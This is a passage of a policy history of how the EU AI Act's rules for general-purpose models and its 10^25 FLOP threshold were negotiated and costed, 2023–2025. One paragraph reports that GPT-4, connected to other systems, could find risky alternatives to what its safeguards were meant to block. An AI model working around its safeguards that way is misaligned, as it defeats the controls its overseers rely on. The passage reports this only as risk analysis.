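The institutions began negotiating over foundation models in earnest in October. At a trilogue on 2 and 3 October, the Commission orally proposed a "two-tier compromise solution", according to press reports relayed in Open Future's *Commission proposes a “two tier compromise solution” for foundation models* (2023). All developers would follow practices such as documentation and testing, and some would have further obligations such as outside audits. After the next trilogue, on 24 October, a deal on these lines seemed close. Parliament had dropped the idea of identical rules for every foundation model.

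Spain held the Council presidency and wrote the draft, which Taylor Wessing (2023), a law firm that followed the talks, dates to 5 November. The draft would have required all developers to document their models' performance and limits and show that they complied with copyright law. Developers of the most powerful models would also have had to register them, assess systemic risks and undergo audits. Akin Gump's *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023) summarises a Spanish proposal of 7 November that gave the Commission exclusive power to investigate and enforce some of the obligations, with access to the models if needed.

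The Council and Parliament disagreed about who should define "most powerful". The Council wanted the Commission to do it through secondary legislation within 18 months of the Act's entry into force. Parliament thought the choice too important to delegate and wanted it made in the Act. This was a reasonable democratic argument, but as with the Council's 2022 rules, writing the details into the law removed the later step at which the Commission would have been expected to assess them.

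The deal then collapsed within days. On 9 November, at a meeting of the Council's working party on telecommunications, Germany, France and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models. The next day, Parliament's team walked out of a negotiating session early because the Council no longer had an agreed position. Kai Zenner, an adviser to the German member Axel Voss, told IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that as he left the room he would have put the Act's chances at "maybe 0% or 10%". By Wednesday 15 November, he was back to estimating a 50% chance that it would pass before the European elections of June 2024.

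### Three governments propose a code instead

On 18 November the governments of Germany, France and Italy circulated a joint paper. They supported "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" and opposed "un-tested norms", according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Germany, France and Italy reach agreement on future AI regulation* (2023). They wanted the Act to regulate applications of AI rather than the technology itself.

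Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* reports that, under the plan, developers would publish a technical data sheet for each model, with its intended uses and the results of studies on bias. A European body would write guidelines. This "mandatory self-regulation" would have required every developer to take part, but authorities could have imposed sanctions only after repeated breaches of the code.

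Two start-ups, Mistral and the German developer Aleph Alpha, were behind much of this. They feared that the rules would put them at a disadvantage against American and Chinese competitors with far more money and computing power. Taylor Wessing attributes the governments' change of course to pressure from national AI companies. TIME later reported that Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, had argued that lawmakers should regulate how others use general-purpose models rather than the models themselves.

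Mistral and Aleph Alpha opposed the tiers, although the stricter duties would have fallen mainly on the leading developers, most of them American, and the tiers were partly meant to spare smaller ones. Both start-ups intended to become leading developers, so they had reason to object to duties that would apply once they succeeded. Aleph Alpha had also just announced funding of about $500 million. It had been one of the three lowest scorers in Stanford's test, so even the lighter transparency duties might have required more change from it than from its rivals. None of this establishes that the rules would have ruined either company, and neither gave a public estimate of their effect that anyone could check.

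Parliament's negotiators also considered it unacceptable to exempt the most powerful models and leave the whole burden on smaller companies that built products with them, Bertuzzi (2024) reported for Euractiv. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small technology firms, agreed and supported requirements for foundation models. DigitalEurope, a trade association whose members included developers of such models, opposed the tiers, as did Google in its own paper. The Open Markets Institute's *Major researchers, think tanks, CSOs support Spanish foundation models risk management approach* records that researchers and civil society groups signed a letter supporting the Spanish approach.

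On 19 November, the Commission proposed a compromise to break the deadlock. It kept two tiers but softened the duties, and it replaced "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI model", the term used in the final Act. Developers would describe each model in a "model card", a short standard document. Models would initially be classed as posing a systemic risk based on the compute used to train them. Non-binding codes of practice would explain how to comply, which gave the three governments something close to the code they wanted, but attached to a law. A meeting on 27 November still ended without progress.

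### Who asked what the rules would cost

By this stage almost everyone in the debate was making claims about cost. The clearest request for an analysis came on 1 December from Stanford CRFM, the centre that had run the June test. Its researchers complained of "phantom societal risks and phantom compliance costs" and wrote that "we need careful cost-benefit analyses". They also challenged developers who called the rules expensive to say which items were onerous.

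They made a start themselves by drafting a compromise text and informally estimating the cost of its basic tier. They judged that 13 of the tier's 16 disclosures, such as stating a model's size or the computing power used to train it, would carry a "minimal" cost. The other three would carry "some cost". These were describing the data sources, summarising the data, and reporting risks and the measures taken against them. They reasoned that developers already have most of this information because they need it to run their business or serve their customers.

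These are the opinions of well-informed outsiders, and they include no currency figure. They also leave out lawyers, although the researchers acknowledged that publishing data sources might need legal review because of liability risk. Although this was the most careful public attempt to cost the rules, the researchers wrote that they could not "confidently price" the upper tier, which in their version included adversarial testing, external audits and cybersecurity. They expected these requirements to cost little compared with building such a model. That is probably right for the largest developers, but a requirement can take up a small share of a very large budget and still be a poor use of money.

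A university in California had called for an analysis, but it had no formal role in the procedure, and none of the EU institutions produced one. The final trilogue began five days later, which left too little time to do so. The Future Society, a think tank, published an estimate on the eve of the agreement. The governments that objected to untested norms proposed the code of conduct rather than a test of them. The signatories of the June letter had complained of costs without asking anyone to measure them. BusinessEurope had called a full impact assessment crucial in 2022, when the Council's much narrower rules were under discussion.

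### Thirty-seven hours in December

The last trilogue opened at three in the afternoon on Wednesday 6 December. Negotiators worked for 22 hours without a break and had agreed on the rules for general-purpose models by the time they stopped on Thursday. They returned on Friday morning to negotiate police use of facial recognition and national security, and finished shortly before midnight on 8 December, after a total of more than 37 hours.

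Agence Europe judged that Parliament's approach to foundation models had prevailed. This was true on the main point of principle, because the Act itself imposed binding duties and codes of practice would only help companies to comply. But Parliament gave up much of the content, as most of the demanding duties in Article 28b either disappeared or now applied only above the threshold.

| Article 28b, for every foundation model | The final Act |
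|---|---|
| Identify and mitigate risks | Only for models with systemic risk |
| Apply data governance to training data | No separate duty, but the documentation describes the data |
| Design for performance, interpretability, safety and cybersecurity | Evaluation and cybersecurity, only for models with systemic risk |
| Reduce energy use | Energy use goes into the documentation |
| Write technical documentation | Yes, except for ordinary open-source models |
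| Run a quality management system | No |
| Register in a public database | No, but providers notify the Commission of models with systemic risk |
| Build in safeguards against unlawful output | No |
| Publish a summary of copyrighted training data | A summary of all training content, plus a copyright policy |

This narrowing probably did more than any other change in 2023 to limit the total cost of the rules. In *Statement by Commissioner Breton* (2023), Thierry Breton, the commissioner responsible, said the negotiators had "carefully calibrated" this approach to avoid excessive burden. He gave no figure for the burden before or after the calibration.

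The governments still had to approve the deal, and France spent January looking for allies to change it or vote it down. Belgium, which had taken over the presidency, offered the text on a take-it-or-leave-it basis. Germany's digital minister, Volker Wissing, dropped his reservations after becoming isolated in his own coalition, and Italy did not want a quarrel while it chaired the G7. The French government was divided, as its culture ministry supported the text for protecting copyright holders. All 27 ambassadors approved the text on 2 February 2024. Bertuzzi reported that France had attached "strict conditions" to its support, including a review of the threshold and criteria for models with systemic risk.

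## How the threshold of 10^25 operations was chosen and defended, 2023–2024

France wanted a review of the 10^25 FLOP threshold, which had entered the text only days before the deal. On 28 November 2023, the draft that the governments' ambassadors were considering set the threshold for the stricter tier at 10^26 FLOP. By 6 December it had been lowered tenfold to 10^25. The threshold largely determines which companies face the stricter duties, and therefore much of what the rules cost.

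### Estimating a model's training compute

The rule of thumb for language models, six operations per parameter for each token of training text, needs only two inputs. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

This is nearly four times the threshold. A model with 70 billion parameters trained on the same text would need about 6.6 × 10^24 FLOP and stay below it. With that amount of text, a model would reach the threshold at about 107 billion parameters.

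Outsiders often know neither a model's size nor how much text its developer used, but they can start from the hardware instead. Bas, in *Operationalising the definition of highly capable AI*, a research note from the Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales, a Spanish-speaking research group on catastrophic risks, describes both methods. The hardware method is:

training compute ≈ number of chips × peak operations per second × utilisation × seconds of training

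Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that the chips achieve, usually 30 to 40 per cent. A company running 10,000 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 operations per second, at 35 per cent utilisation would perform 3.5 × 10^18 operations per second and pass 10^25 after 33 days. A start-up with 300 of the same chips would need three years.

OpenAI has not published either input for GPT-4. The usual estimate, 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks such figures. Bommasani pointed out in *Drawing Lines* that GPT-4 was the most compute-intensive model publicly known in November 2023. The Act's threshold is a little under half of Epoch's estimate, so if the estimate were three times too high, GPT-4 would be below the threshold.

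### The options in late 2023

Just before the final trilogue, the thresholds under discussion ranged from 10^21 to 10^26 FLOP, according to The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023). The highest was 100,000 times the lowest. A university laboratory could pass 10^21 by training a model with one billion parameters on 170 billion tokens. No known model had reached 10^26.

The highest figure had two precedents. In July 2023, Markus Anderljung and other researchers published a paper on regulating frontier AI, the most capable models of the day. They suggested, as "one simple approach", treating any foundation model trained with more than a set amount of compute as potentially dangerous, and gave 10^26 operations as an example. President Biden's executive order of 30 October then used 10^26 for general models and 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as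 DNA. But the order required companies only to report to the government, whereas the EU planned to attach duties on testing, risk mitigation and security to its threshold. Those duties would cost companies more than reporting, so the order's figure would not necessarily suit the EU's rules.

Bas proposed a threshold of 10^24 operations. He counted about ten models from seven organisations above that level, including GPT-4, Google's PaLM 2 and Anthropic's Claude 2. A threshold of 10^23 would have added about twenty more, including the open model BLOOM, whose developers he thought probably could not have afforded to meet the requirements. He also wanted a margin of safety, because users can make a released model more capable with better prompts, additional tools or further training. He tried to weigh risk against burden at both thresholds, but did not quantify the risk or the burden.

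Bas proposed that the Commission set the threshold in secondary legislation and update it regularly, with no number in the Act itself. The Future Society also wanted stricter binding requirements to start at 10^24 operations.

Rishi Bommasani, one of the researchers behind Stanford's June test, argued that the tiers should follow a model's demonstrated impact on society instead of compute. He cited as an example the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, whose strictest duties start at 45 million monthly users in the EU. Most people use foundation models through other companies' products, which makes users hard to count. Bommasani therefore suggested that companies registering a high-risk system in the EU's public database should have to name the models it relied on. Authorities could then see how many high-risk systems depended on each model.

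In early November, Parliament's two lead negotiators drafted four criteria of their own for "high-impact" models, each with a firm threshold, according to IAPP's *AI Act co-rapporteurs to pitch 'high-impact' criteria*. They were due to present the criteria on 9 November, the day Germany, France and Italy came out against binding rules. The Council presidency's draft at the end of November combined compute with the number of business users.

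| Threshold | Who used or proposed it | Models above it in late 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | US order, for biological models only | About 30 of all kinds, by Bas's count |
| 10^24 FLOP | Bas; The Future Society | About 10 |
| 10^25 FLOP | The final Act | Two: GPT-4 and, unconfirmed, one from the start-up Inflection |
| 10^26 FLOP | Anderljung and colleagues; US order; Council presidency's draft of 28 November | None |
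| 10,000 business users in the EU | Council presidency's draft of 28 November | Unknown, since nobody tracked them |

### From 10^26 to 10^25 in eight days

When the Commission first suggested two tiers in early October, it had not settled on a criterion. A Commission official told the news service Contexte that the threshold was "not yet clear" but that "size could be a criterion", according to Open Future. The Commission's compromise of 19 November made training compute the initial test.

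The Council presidency's note of 28 November attached a full draft under which a model could enter the upper tier in three ways. The law would presume that a model had high-impact capabilities above 10^26 FLOP, and that it had a significant impact on the EU market once 10,000 registered business users in the EU had access to it. The AI Office could also place a model in the tier by its own decision.

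Version 4 of the Commission's text, *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems*, dates from 6 December, the day the final trilogue opened. It differs from the earlier draft in several ways:

| | Draft of 28 November | Version 4, 6 December |
|---|---|---|
| Compute above which the law presumes high-impact capabilities | 10^26 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP, counted cumulatively |
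| 10,000 business users | Enough to place a model in the upper tier | One of several criteria the Commission considers when designating a model |
| Who must evaluate models | Every provider | Only providers in the upper tier, who must also do adversarial testing |
| How the Commission updates the threshold | Implementing act | Delegated act |

The first two changes may be connected. With the threshold at 10^26, no model on the market would have met the compute test, and models would have entered the tier through the count of business users. Once that count became only one criterion among several, a 10^26 threshold would have left the tier empty until the AI Office designated a model or someone trained a much larger one. A threshold of 10^25 brought GPT-4 back in. This is a guess from the order of events, since neither text gives this or any other reason. The presidency's covering note to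 ambassadors states that the draft uses two quantitative thresholds but does not explain how they were chosen. Version 4 has draft recitals on systemic risk, copyright and what makes a model general-purpose, but none on the threshold.

The change to evaluations made the choice of number more important. Under the November draft, a provider whose model fell just below the threshold would still have had to evaluate it by state-of-the-art methods, but version 4 removed that obligation for such providers. In little more than a week, the negotiators had moved the threshold by a factor of ten and changed what it triggered.

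The switch to delegated acts was a concession to Parliament. The presidency had told ambassadors that it would insist on implementing acts, because these give governments more say, but that it expected to give way in some cases.

The provisional deal of 7 December kept the threshold at 10^25 operations, according to a compromise document seen by Euractiv and summarised in Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023).

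### The official reasons

The Commission answered questions about the threshold at a press briefing on 11 December, three days after the deal. According to Techzine's *EU lets AI developers determine whether to comply with strictest AI Act*, which draws on TechCrunch's reporting from the briefing, officials said they chose the criterion to include important generative AI models. They did not discuss whether any existing model met it. "We will see what the companies will assess," one official said, arguing that companies were best placed to judge.

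Officials also said they had not written the rules "with certain companies in mind". This is hard to reconcile with the expectation that autumn, repeated in Tech Policy Press's *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk*, that the stricter duties would fall mainly on leading non-European providers. Even if the criterion was neutral in its wording, only one or two models were above 10^25, so anyone who followed the industry could have predicted which companies it would affect.

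The final Act explains the threshold more fully in recital 111, which was not in version 4. According to the recital, systemic risks result from particularly high capabilities, and training compute is "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities" at the current state of the art. The law should therefore have an initial threshold, which should change with technology and be supplemented with other tests. The recital also keeps something of the earlier user test, since a model can also present systemic risks through a "significant impact on the internal market due to its reach". The *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), addressed to the EU's technology commissioner, quotes this passage.

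This is a reasonable argument for having a compute threshold, but it would support 10^24 or 10^26 equally well. The recital adds that thresholds should be strong predictors of a model's generality, capabilities and systemic risk, but it cites no evidence that 10^25 meets that standard.

The European Commission gave its clearest account of the threshold in early 2025, more than a year after the deal, in its published answers to questions. It explains that the threshold exists to capture the most advanced models, and that training a model of this size costs tens of millions of euros. The estimate comes from a 2024 study by Epoch AI, so the negotiators could not have relied on that study in 2023. The figure suggests that a company able to train such a model has substantial funds, but the Commission does not compare it with the cost of complying.

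These documents link the 10^25 threshold only to the most advanced models of the time, which at the end of 2023 were GPT-4 and perhaps one or two others. None of them links it to a level of harm or to a comparison of costs and benefits.

A month after the deal, Kutterer criticised the definitions in the compromise text as "tautologically structured". The text defines a systemic risk as one specific to high-impact capabilities, and high-impact capabilities as those of the most advanced models. A model counts as one of the most advanced if its training used enough compute, so nobody has to measure whether it is dangerous.

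She also looked at the report on risks that OpenAI had published with GPT-4. Researchers had already found most of those risks in smaller models. The new one was that GPT-4, when connected to other systems, could find risky alternatives to things its safeguards were meant to block. Her comparison weakens the idea that 10^25 marks the start of a new class of risk, but doesn't refute it. A familiar risk can become much more serious in a more capable model, for example when the model gives correct advice on making a toxin and a smaller one gave only vague advice.

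Some critics thought the threshold was too high. Hacker (2023), a law professor at the European University Viadrina, urged the Commission in *Statement on the AI Act Trilogue Results* to lower it to 10^24 by delegated act. He argued that GPT-3.5, Claude and Bard already demonstrated systemic risks, and that even smaller models could help people create malware or biological and chemical weapons. He gave no measurements of these risks at either level, so his proposal, like the negotiators' choice of 10^25, rested on judgment.

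### Why regulators count compute

A regulator who wants to influence how a company develops a model needs to identify the model before release. User counts, records of harm and most tests of the finished model come too late for this. Developers know a model's training compute in advance, and the recitals of the final Act rely on this, as the law firm Pinsent Masons points out. The Future Society argued that because a general-purpose model's uses and impact are hard to predict, its size is a practical early indicator of risk.

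A compute threshold also places very little burden on companies it does not cover. The start-up with 300 chips knows without testing anything that it is far below 10^25 operations. If the law used test scores instead, every developer would have to run the tests to find out whether the stricter rules applied.

Bas added that authorities can check the figure. An auditor can compare a developer's claim with its budget, its training logs and the size of its model and dataset, and can treat surprisingly good results from little compute as a warning sign. Large clusters of chips take up space and use a lot of electricity, and only a few cloud companies operate them. But most of these companies are based outside the EU, and Bas acknowledged that the AI Office might need help from foreign authorities to enforce the rules.

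These advantages would matter little unless compute tracked what models can do, which it does for language models, at least on average. Bommasani, who opposed relying on compute alone, accepted that it robustly predicts how well a model does at predicting the next word, the task it is trained on. Bas cited research showing a strong correlation between compute and scores on broader tests.

Training compute predicts individual abilities less well than general capability. Some abilities appear abruptly as models grow, and performance on a few tasks gets worse. The link between compute and risk was weaker still in 2023. Bommasani wrote that nobody had shown that compute robustly predicts the results of risk evaluations, let alone a model's effect on society. There was good evidence that more compute generally produced more capable models, but much less evidence that it produced more dangerous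 ones, as the stricter tier assumes.

### Google's objections

Google made the most detailed case against the threshold in an October 2023 paper, *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI*. It argued that compute tracks capability only while a model's architecture, training method and data stay the same, and that in practice all three keep changing. It cited LLaMA and Mistral 7B, which performed surprisingly well for their size. It also argued that a model trained on carefully checked data with continuous safety testing would be much safer than one trained without them, even if both used the same amount of compute.

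Google also objected to judging models by their number of users. It argued that a model with few users could do great damage if those users made decisions in critical sectors, while millions could use another model for trivial tasks. It wanted regulators to judge models by their performance in tests, and compared this to crash-testing cars rather than inspecting how they are made.

The comparison does not quite work, because every new type of car has to meet crash-safety standards, whereas Google proposed using test results to decide which developers would face the additional duties, including testing itself. A developer that had not tested thoroughly might not know that its model belonged in the stricter tier.

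The tests were also not ready. Google itself called them "still very nascent" and proposed leaving the details to voluntary codes, so the companies under assessment would have helped choose the measure. Bommasani, who had helped design HELM, a well-known set of tests for language models, also thought evaluations were not yet ready for this use. Bas warned that developers could adjust a model to do badly on the tests that mattered. Developers could also escape a compute threshold by training with less compute, but this usually produces a worse model.

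Google had an interest in the outcome. Bas put its PaLM 2 model at 7.3 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the eventual threshold, and Hacker thought the company's new Gemini model might exceed it. But Google's complaint about procedure was fair. It warned that "hasty and substantive changes" to the Act "without proper assessment" might fail to achieve their aims. It wanted an expert authority to set any threshold, based on evidence and consultation. Six weeks later the negotiators changed the number by a factor of ten without publishing a reason.

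### Algorithmic progress

According to estimates that Bas cited, better methods halve the compute needed for a given level of language-model performance every 5 to 13 months. The duties for general-purpose models began to apply 20 months after the December 2023 deal. By then, a developer could have matched a 2023 model trained with 10^25 FLOP by using about 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP at the slower rate of improvement, or about 6 × 10^23 at the faster rate. The new model would be well below the threshold, even though it was as capable as one that the negotiators had wanted to cover.

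This suggests lowering the threshold over time. But chips also get cheaper. Bas cited an estimate that the computing speed a dollar buys doubles every two to three years. As more companies pass 10^25 and the leaders move far beyond it, the threshold covers models that are no longer among the most advanced, which is a reason to raise it. Bas added another reason, that regulators and developers learn to manage the risks of older models, so these need less attention as they fall behind the frontier.

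Whether the threshold should rise or fall over time depends on its purpose. If the stricter tier is meant to cover models that can do specific dangerous things, such as giving useful help with a biological weapon, the threshold should fall as algorithms improve. Such an ability stays dangerous even after another company builds a better model, unless society has found a defence against it. If the tier is meant to cover whichever models are the most advanced at the time, the threshold should rise as those models are trained with more computation. The Act's definition points to the second purpose, while many of the risks in its recitals fit the first. Nobody tied 10^25 to a level of harm in 2023, so a revision can't be checked against an original standard.

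### Distillation and compute spent after training

A developer can also save compute through distillation, which means training a small model on the output of a large one. Google cited this as an example of why compute is a misleading measure. The Commission's later guidelines partly address the problem by counting the compute used to generate training data, but a simple calculation shows that this can make little difference.

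Suppose a company uses a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B to write one trillion tokens of training text. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so writing the text takes roughly 8.1 × 10^23 operations. Training a model with 8 billion parameters on that text takes another 4.8 × 10^22. The total is less than a tenth of the threshold, because it leaves out the far larger amount of compute used to train the 405-billion-parameter model. The small model would not match the large one in everything, but it could come close on some tasks, possibly including dangerous ones.

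Improvements that take little compute after the main training run cause a similar problem. Bommasani gave two examples that can change a model's behaviour a great deal: training it on human feedback and prompting it to reason step by step. The word "cumulative", which the negotiators added by version 4, means that further training counts towards the total, so a company cannot stay below the threshold by splitting one training run into several. But the additional training may be so small a fraction of 10^25 operations that counting it makes no difference.

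The compute a model uses to answer questions does not count as training compute. This omission became more important in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem at length before it answers and does better on hard problems the longer it works. Two models with the same training compute can now differ considerably in what they can do, depending on how much compute their developers or users devote to each answer. Bas replied to this kind of objection that the threshold should be set low enough to allow for later improvements. A lower threshold would bring more models into the tier, both risky and harmless.

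### One number for every kind of model

Bommasani also objected to using the same threshold for text, images and all other types of data. The best image generators of 2023 needed far less compute than the best language models. A threshold high enough to single out GPT-4 would miss them all, including Stable Diffusion, which he linked to the spread of AI-generated pornography. Lowering it to include Stable Diffusion would also bring in many ordinary language models. The US order addressed this problem for biological models by setting a separate, much lower threshold. The EU negotiators kept a single threshold but listed a model's types of input and output among the criteria for designation, giving biological sequences as an example.

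Bommasani acknowledged that his preferred measure, demonstrated impact, can be observed only after a model has been on the market for some time. His method of tracking impact also depended on Parliament's plan to register foundation models in a public database, which the negotiators dropped. He was open to combining measures and thought that compute, if used at all, should be accompanied by other criteria. The final Act comes fairly close to this, with a compute test that applies automatically and a list of other criteria that the Commission can use.

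### Correcting the number afterwards

The negotiators expected the threshold to misclassify some models and gave the Commission and providers ways to correct the errors. The provider of a model above 10^25 operations can try to rebut the presumption. Kutterer traced this option to the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on the largest technology companies. Under that law, companies above certain size limits count as "gatekeepers" unless they show otherwise, and the Commission was already investigating such arguments from Apple and Microsoft about services including iMessage and Bing. Under the Digital Services Act, by contrast, a platform that disagrees with its designation has to go to court. Kutterer thought the negotiators may have allowed rebuttals because so little was known about the systemic risks specific to highly capable models.

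Dangerous models below the threshold are likely to stay misclassified for longer than harmless models above it. The provider of a harmless model has the evidence that it is harmless and a strong reason to present it. To correct the classification of a dangerous model, the Commission has to notice the model, obtain information about it and justify a designation, and the provider has little reason to help.

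The wording of the rebuttal clause also causes difficulty. The November draft, version 4 and the final Act all require a provider to show that its model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risks "due to its specific characteristics". But the threshold was never based on an amount of risk, so a provider cannot know how little risk would be enough. Providers can submit benchmark scores, but this again makes the test a comparison with the most advanced models.

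If the number itself is out of date, the Commission can change it by delegated act. Version 4 only gave the Commission the power to do this, but the final Act requires it to update the thresholds when necessary, as Pinsent Masons explains. An update is necessary when the thresholds no longer reflect the state of the art. The Commission could therefore raise the threshold because the leading models had advanced, without showing that the models it released from the stricter duties were safe. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that by July 2025 the Commission was preparing to brief governments on an update.

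## A think tank's cost estimate on the eve of agreement, December 2023

In early December 2023, as negotiators prepared for the final trilogue, The Future Society published what appears to be the only public estimate in euros of the cost of Parliament's rules for foundation models. It estimated that complying with Article 28b would cost between 0.07 and 1.34 per cent of what a company invests in a large model. It called this cost "negligible" and recommended stricter binding rules than those under negotiation.

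The think tank had already taken a side in September, when it published *Heavy is the Head that Wears the Crown* (2023), a plan for binding, tiered rules. But it set out the assumptions behind its cost estimate in enough detail for anyone to change them and redo the calculations.

The Future Society chose Article 28b because it was the most demanding text proposed and so should give an upper bound on costs. The article covered every foundation model, but the think tank expected the final law to have tiers, so it costed only models trained with 10^24 FLOP or more. It drew on public data, OpenAI's report on GPT-4, and interviews with experts at AI companies and outside evaluators. It described the results as "back-of-the-envelope calculations".

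### The sum for a model at the threshold

| | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal evaluation | €362,500 | €483,000 | €644,000 |
| External evaluation | €101,000 | €138,000 | €410,000 |
| Documentation and quality management | €360,000 | €360,000 | €360,000 |
| Total cost of compliance | €0.82 million | €0.98 million | €1.41 million |
| Investment in the model | €61 million | €234 million | €1,993 million |
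| Compliance as a share of investment | 1.34% | 0.42% | 0.07% |
| Models between this level and the next, late 2023 | 8 | 2 | 0 |

The ten models came from six companies: Anthropic, Baidu, Google, Inflection, Microsoft and OpenAI. Multiplying the cost per model by ten gives a total of about €8.6 million, which The Future Society did not calculate. Supporters of binding rules emphasised how few companies the rules would affect. An open letter quoted in Marcus's *Give me compromise, or give me chaos* put the number at "fewer than 20 regulated entities in the world", each capitalised at more than $100 million.

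For internal evaluation, The Future Society took the testing that developers already did as given and added a team of five for three months. Three would be operations and legal staff on €200,000 a year. The other two would be researchers who try to provoke dangerous behaviour, on €424,906, the highest salary it could find in a job advertisement from Anthropic. For a model at 10^24 FLOP:

(3 × €200,000 + 2 × €424,906) × ¼ year ≈ €362,500

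More capable models are harder to predict, so the think tank assumed the work would take a third longer for each tenfold increase in compute. At 10^25 FLOP, the team would need four months, which brings the cost to €483,000.

The salaries assumed in the estimate are generous, since San Francisco pay is two to three times the European level. The size of the team is much less certain. Article 28b did not specify how much testing was enough, and no technical standards existed, so a regulator might have been satisfied with five people or demanded fifty. With a team of fifty, the total for a 10^25 model would be about €5.3 million, or 2.3 per cent of the investment.

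The external evaluation would take a month. The Future Society allowed for:

- ten days of outside experts' time at $3,000 a day, or about €28,000;
- about €34,000 for the developer's own staff who support them;
- a flat €30,000 for the evaluator's other costs, based on approvals for products such as cars, medical devices and building materials.

One round therefore costs about €92,000. The Future Society assumed that half of all models at 10^25 would fail and need a second round, so the expected cost is 1.5 × €92,000, or €138,000. The increase covers only the repeat test, not finding and correcting the fault, which could cost far more than €92,000 if it required further training. At 10^26 the assumed failure rate is 90 per cent, and the estimate still includes nothing for repairs.

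### Buying chips or renting them

The percentages depend even more on the investment figure. For a 10^25 model, the €234 million consists of €135 million for chips, €58 million for other hardware, €41 million for a year's staff costs and less than €1 million for energy. The Future Society assumed that GPT-4 used 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips at an average of $12,500 each, and scaled the hardware from there in proportion to training compute. It charged the full purchase price to a single model, although a company can reuse the chips for its next model or to serve customers.

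It did this because cloud companies often lacked clusters large enough for such training runs, leading developers were buying their own chips, and raising the capital was the main obstacle to building a model at this level. These are good reasons when judging whether a developer can afford to comply, but the price of renting the chips is a better guide to how much the rules raise the cost of each additional model.

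After the deal, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark estimated the cost of reaching 10^25 operations. In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, he assumed newer Nvidia chips at $2 an hour each, running at 40 per cent of their peak speed. Reaching 10^25 operations would take 3.47 million chip-hours and cost $6.9 million. He added 50 per cent for bugs and failed runs, bringing the total to $10.4 million. The European Commission later put the cost at tens of millions of euros.

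| Cost of a 10^25 model | €0.98 million as a share of it |
|---|---|
| The Future Society's full investment, €234 million | 0.42% |
| Training alone, at €30 million | 3.3% |
| Training alone, at €10 million | 9.8% |
| Training at €10–30 million, plus The Future Society's €41 million for staff | 1.4–1.9% |

The last row is probably the fairest comparison for a company that rents its chips, because nobody can develop a model without staff. The share in that row is three to five times the published figure but still small. The result for GPT-4 is similar. The Future Society put the investment in GPT-4 at €457 million, whereas Stability AI's *Grassroots innovation in open models* cites an OpenAI disclosure that training the model cost $100 million. Using the lower amount raises the share from 0.22 to about 1.1 per cent.

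Another weakness is that The Future Society applied the same staff figure, half of OpenAI's staff costs for 2022, to models of every size. At 10^24 FLOP, this figure makes up two-thirds of the investment. A start-up with a quarter of those staff costs would spend nearly 3 per cent of its investment on compliance, about twice the published share.

Compliance costs would have weighed more heavily on smaller developers, who fall just below The Future Society's range. By the same method, the hardware for a model at 10^23 FLOP costs €1.9 million, and the flat €360,000 for documentation and quality management would be nearly a fifth of that. Article 28b covered such models, and Bas counted about twenty between 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP. *Automated Compliance*, published in 2026, makes the general point that large firms can bear compliance costs more easily than start-ups, though it also expects AI to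 make some compliance tasks cheaper.

### One medical device, three arguments

The €360,000 consists of €30,000 for technical documentation and €330,000 for a quality management system, the written procedures and internal checks a company uses to make sure it follows the rules. The Future Society credited the figures to the European Commission's 2021 impact assessment, but the €330,000 comes from the support study that outside consultants wrote for the Commission. It is the top of the study's range, which starts at €193,000.

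The consultants had based that range on interviews with Koen Cobbaert, a specialist in health software at Philips. He described a company with 100 employees that was bringing one medical device to market and had no quality system yet. The Commission left this cost out of its own assessment. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Commission staff explained that most companies making AI systems already had quality systems, so counting the cost would be "misleading".

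Moving the figure from a medical device to a foundation model introduced several errors, and they do not all point the same way:

- The €330,000 already includes up to €30,000 for product documentation, which The Future Society then added again.
- It leaves out €71,400 a year for audits and a compliance officer.
- It values labour at €32 an hour, less than a third of the lowest salary that The Future Society used elsewhere. Most experts at the consultants' own workshop thought this too low.
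- In the consultants' formula, about half of the set-up cost rises with the number of employees. Extending it to a company of 500 gives about €990,000, although they intended it only for firms of up to 100.
- A company sets up a quality system once, but The Future Society charged all of it to each model.
- A company that already had such a system would pay only €118,000 to €175,000.

Industry groups were using the same interviews. On 23 November, 33 trade associations warned in DigitalEurope's *Let’s give AI in Europe a fighting chance* (2023) that a firm with 50 employees could pay "well over €300,000" to put one AI product on the market. Their footnote leads to the same support study, where the consultants had scaled Cobbaert's figures down to a firm of that size and added a year of upkeep, giving a range of €216,000 to €319,000. The associations cited the top of that range.

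The figure was not an estimate for foundation models either. DigitalEurope had already cited it in December 2022, six months before Parliament adopted Article 28b, and cited it again on the day of the deal in *A milestone agreement, but at what cost?* (2023). The associations and The Future Society reached opposite conclusions from nearly the same sum, about €300,000, because they compared it with different budgets. It is a serious expense for a firm of 50 people but negligible for a company that has just spent €234 million.

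Axel Voss, a German member of Parliament, had put the cost of a quality system still higher, at €400,000 or more, enough to cut the profits of an average small or medium-sized firm by 40 per cent (Voss 2022). The same €400,000 had appeared in a 2021 paper by the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. CEPS, the research institute behind the support study, suggested in *Clarifying the costs for the EU’s AI Act* (2021) that the think tank had reached this figure by adding a year's upkeep to the top of the range. CEPS also stressed that only companies without any quality system would pay the full amount.

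So the public debate on cost relied heavily on one expert's account of a medical-device company. The main alternative was Stanford CRFM's informal list of ratings. No developer appears to have published its own figure for Article 28b.

### Costs outside the calculation

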